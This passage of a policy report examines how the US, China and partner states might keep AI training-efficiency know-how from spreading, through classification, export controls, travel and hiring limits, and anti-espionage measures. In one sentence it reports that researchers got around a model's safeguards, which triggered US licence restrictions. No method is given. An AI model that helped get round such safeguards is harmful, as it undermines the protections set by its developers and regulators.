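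The presidential directive NSDD-189 conflicts with the MIRI draft, under which "controlled" research would remain unclassified but the government would monitor it. The conflict would not be hard to remove, since a president can revoke the directive and Congress can override it by statute. But universities have based their rules on it for four decades and would resist the change.

### Whether the United States could classify AI research

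The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. Mark and Scher think it probably protects training and inference algorithms, which engineers write, read and debate, but not model weights, which serve as instructions to a machine. A law against publishing a new algorithm would then lead to "prior restraints", orders that stop speech before it happens. American courts presume these are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test Mark and Scher draw from the case, a court may block publication only if it will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

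An efficiency method doesn't fit that test well. Someone who read a paper on low-precision training would still need chips, data, engineers and months of training to build a dangerous model, and a disaster would then happen only if someone misused the model or lost control of it. The damage might be irreparable, but it would hardly be immediate. Mark and Scher support classification, but they admit that the government would need hard evidence and that no clear precedent treats a speculative risk as enough, even a risk of extinction. The government would probably have a better case for suppressing the attacks on cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026, because those threaten systems already in use.

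The best reply to this objection is that the government can secure silence by agreement. Frank Snepp, a CIA officer, had promised by contract to submit any writing about the agency for review, but he published a book without doing so. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced the contract, and the government took his profits. The United States could make similar promises a condition of working on large training runs, under a licence that the company running them needs anyway. The promises would cover the few thousand technical staff at the leading companies, whose employment contracts already forbid them to disclose secrets, but not a graduate student who discovers one of their methods independently.

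Mark and Scher also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), mainly to defend limits on releasing models. In that case, the Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even peaceful training, without requiring proof that a group was about to attack. The case applies more narrowly to know-how, because the Court distinguished help coordinated with a foreign group from independent speech. The ruling therefore supports a ban on teaching a method to an outside state's laboratory more strongly than a ban on publishing it.

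No existing agency could classify AI research on its own authority. Under the "major questions" doctrine, the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher find no statute that does so for classifying AI research. Even with a new statute, an ordinary rule could take 90 days of White House review, 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of final review. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves in those eight months. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, and the existing exceptions for military and foreign affairs might already cover some of its work.

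### Export control and the exemption for published work

The Export Administration Regulations are the main American rules for civilian technology with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under a 2018 statute. They cover goods, software and "technology", defined as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Emailing controlled technology to a foreign laboratory counts as an export.

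Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California is an export under US regulations. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. An employer therefore needs a licence to share information with a Chinese engineer on a work visa whenever it would need one to send the same information to China.

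In the United States, the Commerce Control List mainly determines whether exporting technical knowledge requires a licence. The list describes items such as chips and chipmaking equipment in great technical detail, but it has no general entry for machine-learning methods that save compute. An American laboratory can usually explain such a method to a foreign engineer without a licence, unless it knows that the recipient or use is forbidden, as with work for a Chinese military intelligence agency.

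BIS could add an entry, but the regulations do not apply to published information, so an author can take an unclassified method outside them by posting it publicly. The regulations also exempt fundamental research, which they define much as NSDD-189 does. If BIS listed a training method, a company would need a licence to explain it privately to a Chinese employee but could still publish it openly. Export control is therefore effective only when the holder of the know-how already wants to keep it secret.

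The second exemption also applies only if researchers have accepted no limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. A university laboratory that agreed to withhold papers under a norm of restraint could lose the exemption. If the subject were on the list, the laboratory would have to check its students' nationalities before discussing the work with them.

### Encryption in the 1990s

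The United States has tried before to control know-how that fits on a few pages. Until late 1996, the State Department treated most encryption software as a munition. Companies could easily export only weak products, typically with 40-bit keys, so for years many foreign users of American web browsers had poor security. The controls therefore slowed the spread of strong encryption, at least in mass-market products.

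US export controls on encryption were much worse at containing the methods. In 1994 officials let the engineer Phil Karn export a printed book on cryptography that contained source code, but refused to let him export the same code on a floppy disk. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, later printed its source code as books, shipped them to Europe and scanned the code back into a computer.

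Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls. He had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, and the State Department told him that he needed an arms exporter's licence to publish it. A district court held in 1996 that source code was speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel found the licensing scheme to be an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the question remains open.

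The government had other reasons to relax its export controls on encryption. In 1997 another Berkeley student, Ian Goldberg, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of university computers. A 1999 survey from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so foreigners could already buy the kind of encryption that American companies were not allowed to sell them. Online commerce also needed strong encryption, and American companies did not want to make a weak version for export. From January 2000, companies could sell most encryption products abroad after a single review, and programmers could post open source code after notifying the government.

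Fewer people would work to spread a method that saves compute in large training runs than worked to spread encryption, because the method is useful only to organisations with many chips, while anyone with a personal computer could use encryption. But the controls on encryption lost much of their purpose once foreign developers offered equivalents, and Chinese developers already publish efficiency methods such as GRPO.

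### What American rules cover for AI

American export controls on AI still deal mainly with chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first to put model weights on the control list. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but not the methods used to train them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the entry for weights on 19 November 2026, according to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

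The new rule has no replacement for that entry. It concerns companies that rent chips abroad because they cannot import them, which BIS (2026) describes as a way around existing restrictions. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of computing, on the BIS scale of chip performance, to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That limit equals roughly 760 H100s. By MIRI's figures, a training run on that many chips could reach the draft's prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. The limit is therefore far too high to serve MIRI's proposed agreement as a control on an outside state's training runs.

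Commerce stretched export law much further on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Officials were worried about cyberattacks after Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). At the end of the month the government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 and let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 (AP, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026).

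Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a named company without public rulemaking. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes using one to control access to a model as unprecedented.

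The legal dispute over what counts as a "release" of technology bears directly on distillation. Harvard Law Review argues that answering a prompt does not release a model's technology, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Commerce could reply that access is enough for a rival to distil the model. Harvard Law Review counters that giving a foreigner inside the United States object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Harvard Law Review's reading of the present rules seems the better one. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology.

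An unpublished training method fits existing law more easily, because explaining a method reveals it. BIS could perhaps send letters about such methods to all the leading American companies in a single day, but it would have to describe the methods and find a legal ground for controlling them. The controls would affect the companies' foreign engineers first. Rozenshtein warned that even a control limited to weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix a model's problems. According to a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press, Commerce's letter easing the order on Mythos 5 expressly exempted Anthropic's foreign employees.

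### China's controls

China has two partly overlapping systems for controlling technology exports, as lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun explained in April 2026. The older one rests on a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies, which the government first issued in 2001 and revised in July 2025. That was the fourth revision, by the count in *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a guide from the Japanese trade agency JETRO. The other system, under the Export Control Law of 2020, covers items and technologies with both civilian and military uses. The Ministry of Commerce's notice of the 2025 revision, *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), assigns dual-use technologies to this second system.

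China bans the export of technologies it classes as prohibited. To export a restricted technology, a company needs approval before substantive negotiations and an export licence after it signs the contract. A transfer can be a sale, a licensing deal, an investment or technical services, so sending engineers abroad to teach a restricted method can count as an export. China's Export Control Law also applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides a controlled item to a foreign one, which resembles the American "deemed export" rule.

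China used the catalogue in 2020 to keep control of TikTok's recommendation algorithm. In August, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for personalised recommendations to the restricted list. From then on, any sale that included the algorithm needed Beijing's approval.

The Manus case went further because the company, which makes an AI agent, had already left China, moving its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese law on export control, technology exports and overseas investment. Beijing then blocked the $2 billion deal, as The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports, and the parties had to unwind it. Several other start-ups, including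 Moonshot, began to consider moving their overseas holding companies back to China. China was restricting its AI researchers' foreign travel in the same period.

Unwinding a purchase can return shares and money but cannot remove what Meta's engineers learned from Manus while the deal stood, so the case serves mainly to warn other founders against selling. That warning may be quite effective, since founders usually have families, investors or colleagues in China. Han Kun's lawyers also say that regulators have scrutinised core AI technology more deeply since 2025 and are looking beyond changes of ownership.

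On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in Chinese state media, counts 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents built for defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Exporters would need licences for models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). They would also need licences for some AI chip and memory chip designs.

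The proposal has wide exemptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, as well as the use of Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Running a model abroad would still count as an export if the model contained restricted technology. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day of the announcement, and the public could comment until 15 November. In July, officials had discussed stricter measures with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, which might have cut off foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models.

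A parameter limit is poorly suited to controlling efficiency know-how. Better methods let a developer get the same capabilities from a smaller model, so the more efficient model may fall below the limit and need no licence. The clause on world-leading capabilities could fill this gap, depending on how officials define such capabilities. The proposal still goes further than American law in one respect by directly controlling the core technology behind some models, which seems to include unpublished training methods.

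### What the parties would have to harmonise

Each country wrote its rules for its own purposes, and the American ones single out China by name. If both countries joined an agreement, they would have to apply these laws to outside states and make them match. Otherwise an outside state could obtain a method from whichever party had the weaker rule.

| Point of law | United States | China | What the parties would need |
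|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished training methods | No general entry on the control list | Core technology of some large models, if the October proposal takes effect | One list, with the same definitions |
| Published methods | Exempt | Exempt under the proposal | A common rule on what authors may publish |
| Use of a model over the internet | Disputed | Exempt under the proposal | The same limits on customers |
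| Foreigners inside the country | Release to them can be an export | Providing controlled items to them can be an export | A shared definition of an outsider |

The closest precedent is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. By the end, its 17 members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom had no treaty. Its members met in Paris and agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses. They decided by unanimity, so any member could block another's request to sell a listed item. Each government then wrote the lists into its own law and enforced them.

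That last arrangement was its main weakness. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for making submarine propellers, with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. To get its export licence, Toshiba Machine described them as simpler machines. The Japanese and Norwegian authorities missed the deception, and other members learned of it only years later. Analysts still dispute how much the machines helped Soviet submarines. A training method would be far harder for customs to detect than a milling machine, because it doesn't have to be shipped as a physical object.

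The United States, CoCom's largest member, also tried to shift the emphasis of export controls from goods to know-how. In 1976 a Defense Department panel under Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, concluded that design and manufacturing knowledge mattered more than finished products, and that it spread most effectively through training, joint ventures and the sale of whole factories. Congress then ordered a list of militarily critical technologies. The first version ran to hundreds of pages, and the government kept the full text secret. A list of efficiency know-how would probably also be long and secret, because officials tend to include whatever might matter, and outside states could use a public list to learn what to look for.

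A joint AI list would also have to change quickly. CoCom reviewed its full list only every few years for much of its existence, but if efficiency triples each year, compute requirements fall ninefold in two years. The parties could let a technical body add methods immediately, subject to later objection. Licences to share a listed method with an outside state could still require unanimity, so that any party could stop the transfer.

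The Wassenaar Arrangement imposes weaker controls than CoCom, which it replaced in 1996. Its 42 members, including Russia but not China, agree on common control lists, but each decides alone which licences to grant. Its rules also exempt public-domain information and basic scientific research, so most advanced economies have built those exemptions into their law. European Union law generally controls information according to where it goes and has no general equivalent of the American deemed export rule. A German laboratory could therefore explain a listed method to a visiting scientist in Munich without a licence in some cases where an American laboratory would need one.

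Publication would be the hardest point for the United States and China to settle. China's government can order a university to withhold a paper, but an American court might well strike down such an order from the US government. Chinese negotiators could fairly object that their scientists would have to withhold their work while American academics went on publishing. The United States could offer binding secrecy agreements for company staff and participants in government projects, and perhaps a voluntary norm for everyone else. China would have to decide whether that was enough to justify restricting its own universities.

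## Limits on the movement of researchers

Secrecy and export laws govern what a researcher may publish, send or explain. But a researcher who takes a job in an outside state can pass on know-how just by doing the job, and no official at home would see it. The parties may therefore want to limit where people with recent knowledge of training methods can travel or work. China already limits the foreign travel of some AI researchers. The United States does little to stop researchers from leaving and has focused on who may enter.

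### What people know that papers leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people carry with them and pass on by working together, and that documents do not fully capture. The classic demonstration is a 1974 study by the sociologist Harry Collins of British laboratories trying to copy a new gas laser from Canada. The design had been published, but no laboratory built a working laser from written sources alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and even those people did not always know which details of their own apparatus mattered.

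Training a large model seems to depend on a lot of knowledge gained through experience. An engineer who has done it knows which sudden rises in error will correct themselves, how far to trust a result from a small test, and which plausible ideas have already failed. Claude Fable 5's failure to match a published training method from the paper alone is consistent with this, although a good human team might have succeeded.

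Limits on movement can only protect know-how that takes weeks or months of shared work to pass on. Some efficiency know-how can be put into words, and an engineer under a travel ban can still explain the central idea of a new design over the phone.

### Learning by hiring

Economists use the term "learning by hiring" when a firm acquires technology by hiring people from better-informed organizations. Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu tested the idea in 2003, using the patents of engineers who had moved from American firms to foreign ones. The new employer was more likely to gain knowledge if it was not already committed to its own methods and if the engineer's expertise was far from its own. A young AI laboratory in an outside state would probably meet both conditions.

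Liang Mong-song, a senior researcher at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, left in 2009 and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued, and Taiwanese courts barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. By then, Samsung had caught up with TSMC in a difficult new generation of transistors. In 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and in 2019 SMIC began mass-producing a similar generation. Nobody can tell how much of either company's progress came from Liang and how much from its spending. But the court order covered only Samsung and had expired by 2017, so it did not stop Liang from taking this experience to SMIC.

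In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), Li, Zheng and colleagues used about 535 million employment records to map how AI workers moved between firms from 2010 to 2022, with separate networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The top tenth of hiring firms took 73% of AI recruits in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. When a firm became more central in the network, its market value tended to rise the following year, by about 2.3% for each standard deviation of centrality, after controlling for its number of AI staff. The firms a company hires from therefore seem to matter, as well as the number of people it hires.

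Li and colleagues also found that about 27% of the most central firms in the American AI network dropped out of the leading group each year, compared with under 10% in the network for other jobs. A newcomer with money can apparently hire its way into that group. The study is only indirect evidence about know-how, because it measures company value and doesn't track techniques passing from one firm to another. It also leaves out China and every move between the three markets, which are the moves that would matter to an agreement.

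### Why trade-secret law does not keep people in place

A company can sue an engineer who leaves with its files or reveals a specific secret method, such as a way of filtering training data. It usually cannot sue over the engineer's general skill, even if the engineer acquired all of it at the company's expense. Courts make this distinction because people could not otherwise change jobs within their own occupation. The distinction is hard to apply to AI training, where much of the valuable knowledge is judgement about what is likely to work.

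American law generally favors workers' freedom to change jobs. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal court cannot forbid someone to take a job, and it can place conditions on the job only if there is evidence of threatened misuse of trade secrets, not merely because of what the person knows. Nearly all noncompete agreements, which bar a departing employee from joining a competitor, are unenforceable in California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based.

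Other countries give employers more power to restrict where their staff work next. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to noncompete terms of up to a year and paid them during that time. Chinese law permits noncompete terms of up to two years for staff who know confidential information, as long as the employer pays them monthly compensation.

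A paid waiting period suits know-how that goes out of date quickly. At the usual rate of progress, an engineer who has been away for a year knows methods that need about three times as much compute as the newest ones. The waiting period helps only under shared secrecy, where research continues. Under a research ban, the engineer's knowledge would be almost as valuable to an outside state after a year as it was on the first day.

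### Where AI researchers work

The best current figures on where researchers work come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences. They define a researcher's "origin" as the country of their first degree, which is only a rough guide to nationality.

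| Measure | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers of Chinese origin | 46% | 57% |
| Researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

Researchers of American origin made up 13% of the 2025 sample, and 89% of them worked in the United States. The share who worked where they came from was 77% for South Korea and 60% for Europe. The United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. These net figures match the difference between the number of researchers who work in each country and the number who took their first degree there, so they describe movement over whole careers rather than moves made in 2025.

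News outlets covered the result in the last row of the table. A New York Times article of 6 October 2026, republished by The Straits Times as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), reported that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States, only one in China had "made the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) described that one researcher as having moved from the United States to China.

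The number is right, but it compares Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States with American-origin researchers working in China. Readers could easily mistake it for a comparison of people leaving China with people coming back. A researcher who studied in Beijing, took a doctorate at Stanford and went home is a Chinese-origin researcher in China, so the ratio leaves them out. A Chinese citizen who went to college in the United States and then returned counts as an American-origin researcher in China. The ratio also reflects the sizes of the two groups. The sample has about 4.4 times as many researchers of Chinese origin as of American origin, so a Chinese-origin researcher was roughly seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-origin one was to work in China.

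The number of researchers who return home is more useful for an agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) tracked Chinese researchers who were working in the United States when they had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that of 100 such researchers, 87 were still in the United States in 2025, ten had returned to China and three were elsewhere.

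Johnston and Zegart (2026), in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, appear to contradict this. Of the DeepSeek contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, and most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States went back. The results differ largely because Carnegie started with people in the United States and checked who had left, while Johnston and Zegart started with contributors to a Chinese company, most of whom one would expect to find in China. Returning is fairly rare among Chinese researchers in the United States, but a few returners can matter a great deal to one laboratory. The 80 DeepSeek contributors who had ever had an American affiliation were the most cited group in the study.

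All these figures come from published papers, so they undercount the staff of closed laboratories, who publish little. Those staff matter most here because they know the unpublished methods.

### China's exit controls

China has expanded its controls on AI researchers in steps since early 2025. Only one of these steps is an official published rule, and most of what outsiders know about the controls comes from unnamed sources.

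In March 2025, Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, for fear of data leaks, theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. The Information reported the same month that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. The government confirmed neither report.

The next known targets were the founders of Manus, the company that Meta had agreed to buy. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on trade controls, notes press reports that in March 2026 the authorities barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China. In May, *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long placed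 such limits on academics and executives of state-owned companies, but extending them to private AI companies was new. Bloomberg's anonymous sources did not make clear whether the need for approval depended on seniority or type of work.

The official rule is a State Council regulation, Order No. 841, which Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced on 31 July and which took effect on 15 September. Under Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other central departments may stop a citizen from leaving the country if that person has violated rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no maximum term for this ban, although its other bans last between six months and three years.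 Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to seek redress, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

Lawyers disagree about whom the rule covers. Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, read it as requiring an actual violation, so a person's occupation or employer is not enough. CISTEC thinks it also supports bans on people who merely threaten national security. The wording supports Song and Guan's reading, but that reading may protect researchers less than it seems to, because the older exit law already lets central departments bar people they consider a danger to national security from leaving. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore, quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), expects outsiders to learn the rule's scope only from cases.

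On 28 September Bloomberg reported, again from unnamed sources, that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, adds that the requirement is not a complete ban, that it is unclear whether it covers every restricted person's family, and that Beijing plans to add more people over time.

If Bloomberg's accounts are accurate, China has an approval system that goes well beyond its published regulation, Order No. 841, which punishes violations. The reported system applies to people who have done nothing wrong, and to their families. A government negotiating with China would find it hard to match or verify controls that Beijing has not acknowledged.

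### American limits on entry and hiring

American controls mostly affect researchers early in their careers. Since June 2020, a presidential proclamation has kept out many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the US government links to China's military. In September 2025, President Trump ordered a $100,000 payment for many new petitions for the H-1B, the main US visa for skilled foreign workers. China introduced a visa for young scientists at about the same time and offered large research grants.

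An entry limit can prevent some transfer of tacit knowledge because it stops a person before they have learned anything in an American laboratory, but it also leaves them free to build a career in China. Ma and Yang name the visa restrictions and the growth of China's AI industry as the two likely reasons why more Chinese researchers now stay at home. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports Johnston and Zegart's conclusion that visa curbs and export controls cannot close the talent gap by themselves, because China now produces leading researchers who have never studied or worked abroad.

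The United States also depends heavily on the people such rules would exclude. KrASIA cites a finding that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, and Ma and Yang found that the share rose four percentage points by 2025. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article by Ma, cites an estimate that 15% of the contributors to GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university. Ma recommends in the article that the 2020 proclamation be repealed.

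A third kind of American rule restricts work instead of travel. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they lived, to have a licence to support advanced chip production in China. Several companies quickly withdrew American staff from Chinese factories, and some engineers had to choose between their job and their citizenship. A 2022 law bars many former US intelligence employees from working for a foreign government in the 30 months after they leave. Under either rule a person can still visit family or attend a conference abroad. This approach fits the later version of MIRI's draft agreement, which would track researchers' employment but not their whereabouts.

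### Paying scientists to stay

The collapse of the Soviet Union left tens of thousands of weapons scientists with little or no pay. In 1992 Russian officers stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to jobs in North Korea. The same year, the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. It paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, usually part-time and at their existing institutes. It sent the payments directly to the scientists, free of Russian tax. Over two decades the centre supported tens of thousands of people for less than $1 billion.

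Evaluations were generally favourable but could not show how many scientists the centre had kept from working for hostile states. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian scientists for a 2005 study. Roughly a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as Iran or North Korea, and those who had received Western grants were less willing. The result is encouraging, but the survey measured intentions, and the scientists who won grants may have had better prospects anyway.

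American government auditors were more critical. In 2001 they found that the centre could check what scientists did on its projects, but not what they did with the rest of their time or after a project ended. A 2007 audit of a similar programme run by the US Energy Department found that more than half of the scientists on the projects it examined did not claim to have weapons experience. Scientists without that experience still had a financial reason to join, and managers who wanted to report high numbers of participants had little reason to turn them away.

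The money also could not reach everyone. In 2011, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran with high-explosives technology. The expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002 and, according to one of the agency's member states, had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. Russia left the centre in 2015, and the centre moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan.

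An AI version would be harder to fund. Small grants made a large difference to Soviet scientists because their salaries had collapsed, while leading AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world. Paying $1 million a year to each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff whom MIRI counted at the top companies would cost $5 billion a year, more than five times what the centre spent in two decades. Governments could afford that, and could spend less by concentrating on the few hundred people who know the most. But many of these people chose the work because they wanted to build the most capable systems, which a research ban would forbid. Shared secrecy avoids much of this problem because the researchers would keep their jobs.

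### Whether restrictions backfire

Critics argue that restrictions drive away the people they are meant to keep. The overseas Chinese site Aboluowang reported that Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, advised people to leave China before the September rules took effect. According to a summary by InternetUA, Bloomberg's report on families suggests that Chinese researchers with global ambitions may now decide to leave early in their careers. Ma told a Singaporean newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

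No data yet show whether China's controls have had this effect. The share of researchers who stay in China rose from 57% to 69%, but mostly before the 2026 controls, so the rise is not evidence either way. IANS gives the same caution about recent American visa limits, because many of the researchers in the 2025 sample decided where to live years earlier.

The critics' best example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology who had applied for US citizenship. American officials suspected him of communism and withdrew his security clearance in 1950, but they refused to let him leave the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. In 1955 they let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. The delay made his knowledge of particular American projects less useful, but it did not reduce his ability to organise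 a rocket programme, which was the skill China lacked.

Part of the backfire argument rests on confusing lost talent with leaked know-how. It hurts Chinese science when a student leaves China at 22 to avoid a future travel ban, or when a Chinese researcher in California decides never to return. But the student has not yet learned any secret methods, and the researcher carries none to an outside state. The argument is stronger against restrictions on people who already have the know-how and could take it to an outside state, particularly when officials announce the rule in advance and give them time to leave.

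The number of researchers affected would also depend on which states joined the agreement. About three-quarters of the researchers in the 2025 sample worked in the United States or China. If both countries were parties, a move from one to the other would not breach the agreement, though each government might still dislike it. The parties would need to restrict only moves to outside states, which should affect far fewer people.

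If China stayed outside the agreement, the United States would have to worry about a large group of its own best researchers, most of whom intend to stay. For a rough calculation based on the follow-up of the 2019 researchers, suppose the United States excluded Chinese-origin researchers from sensitive work, and this kept know-how from five of the ten who would have returned to China. If offense or frustration at the exclusion also led more than about 6% of the 87 who would otherwise have stayed to leave for China, more experienced people would go there than without the exclusion. Those who left would know less about the newest methods but would still have their general skill. A rule that applied equally to everyone with access to secret methods, whatever their nationality, would cause less resentment and would also cover Americans willing to work abroad.

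The best argument for restrictions is that they can be useful without stopping every researcher from moving, or stopping anyone for long. CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes a researcher at the Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore who expects prominent researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," said the researcher, who saw this as a loss. For parties trying to delay an outside state, it would be a partial success, since a famous scientist who arrives without a team of experienced engineers may achieve little for some time. Much depends on whether the outside state can also recruit people to stay where they are and spy for it.

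### The right to leave

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights states that everyone has the right to leave any country, including their own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes this right binding on the states that have ratified it. The United States has ratified the covenant, while China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. The covenant allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary to protect national security or a few other interests.

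The committee that interprets the covenant takes a narrow view of that exception. In 1999 it said that a state may not prevent someone from leaving merely because the person holds state secrets, an example that applies almost directly to AI researchers. Any restriction must also be proportionate and no more intrusive than necessary. The committee had good reason to be wary, since the Soviet Union had for years cited secrecy to refuse exit visas to Jewish citizens, many of whom knew nothing of military value.

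The European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Russia had refused a passport to a man who had left his job at a state rocket design office years earlier. The court found a violation, observing that he could have passed on any secrets without going abroad, so keeping him in the country did little to protect them. A government could answer that tacit knowledge is different, because an engineer passes it on by working beside other people. That is a reasonable argument for restricting a job in a foreign laboratory, but a poor one for stopping a holiday, and it gives no support for restricting an engineer's spouse and children.

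American law gives the government some power to restrict travel abroad. The Supreme Court recognised a right to such travel in 1958, but in 1981 it let the State Department revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who had announced a campaign to expose the agency's agents overseas and begun to carry it out. An AI engineer who wants a better job in another country has done nothing comparable, so the government would have a stronger legal case if it relied on a contract that the engineer signed before receiving access to secret methods.

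Such contracts could bar researchers from working for laboratories in outside states for a fixed period, with full pay and a right of appeal, without restricting their travel. Under shared secrecy, a limit of two or three years would be defensible because the methods would be well out of date by then. Under a research ban, the methods would not go out of date in the same way, so the parties would have to choose between letting the limit expire while the know-how was still useful and extending it for as long as the agreement lasted.

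## Espionage and leaks, and what it takes to stop them

Contracts and export laws restrain people who intend to obey them, but do little to stop an employee who sells a training method, a foreign intelligence service that breaks into a company's systems, or an engineer who reveals too much at a conference. Parties that want to keep efficiency know-how secret have to guard against all three for as long as it remains useful to an outside state.

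### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

A company can guard a model's weights on its servers, but a training method may be spread across code, design documents, slides for management, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Some methods are too large to leak in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to take than a small trick. But many techniques are useful only if engineers across the company know them, which makes each of those engineers a possible source of a leak.

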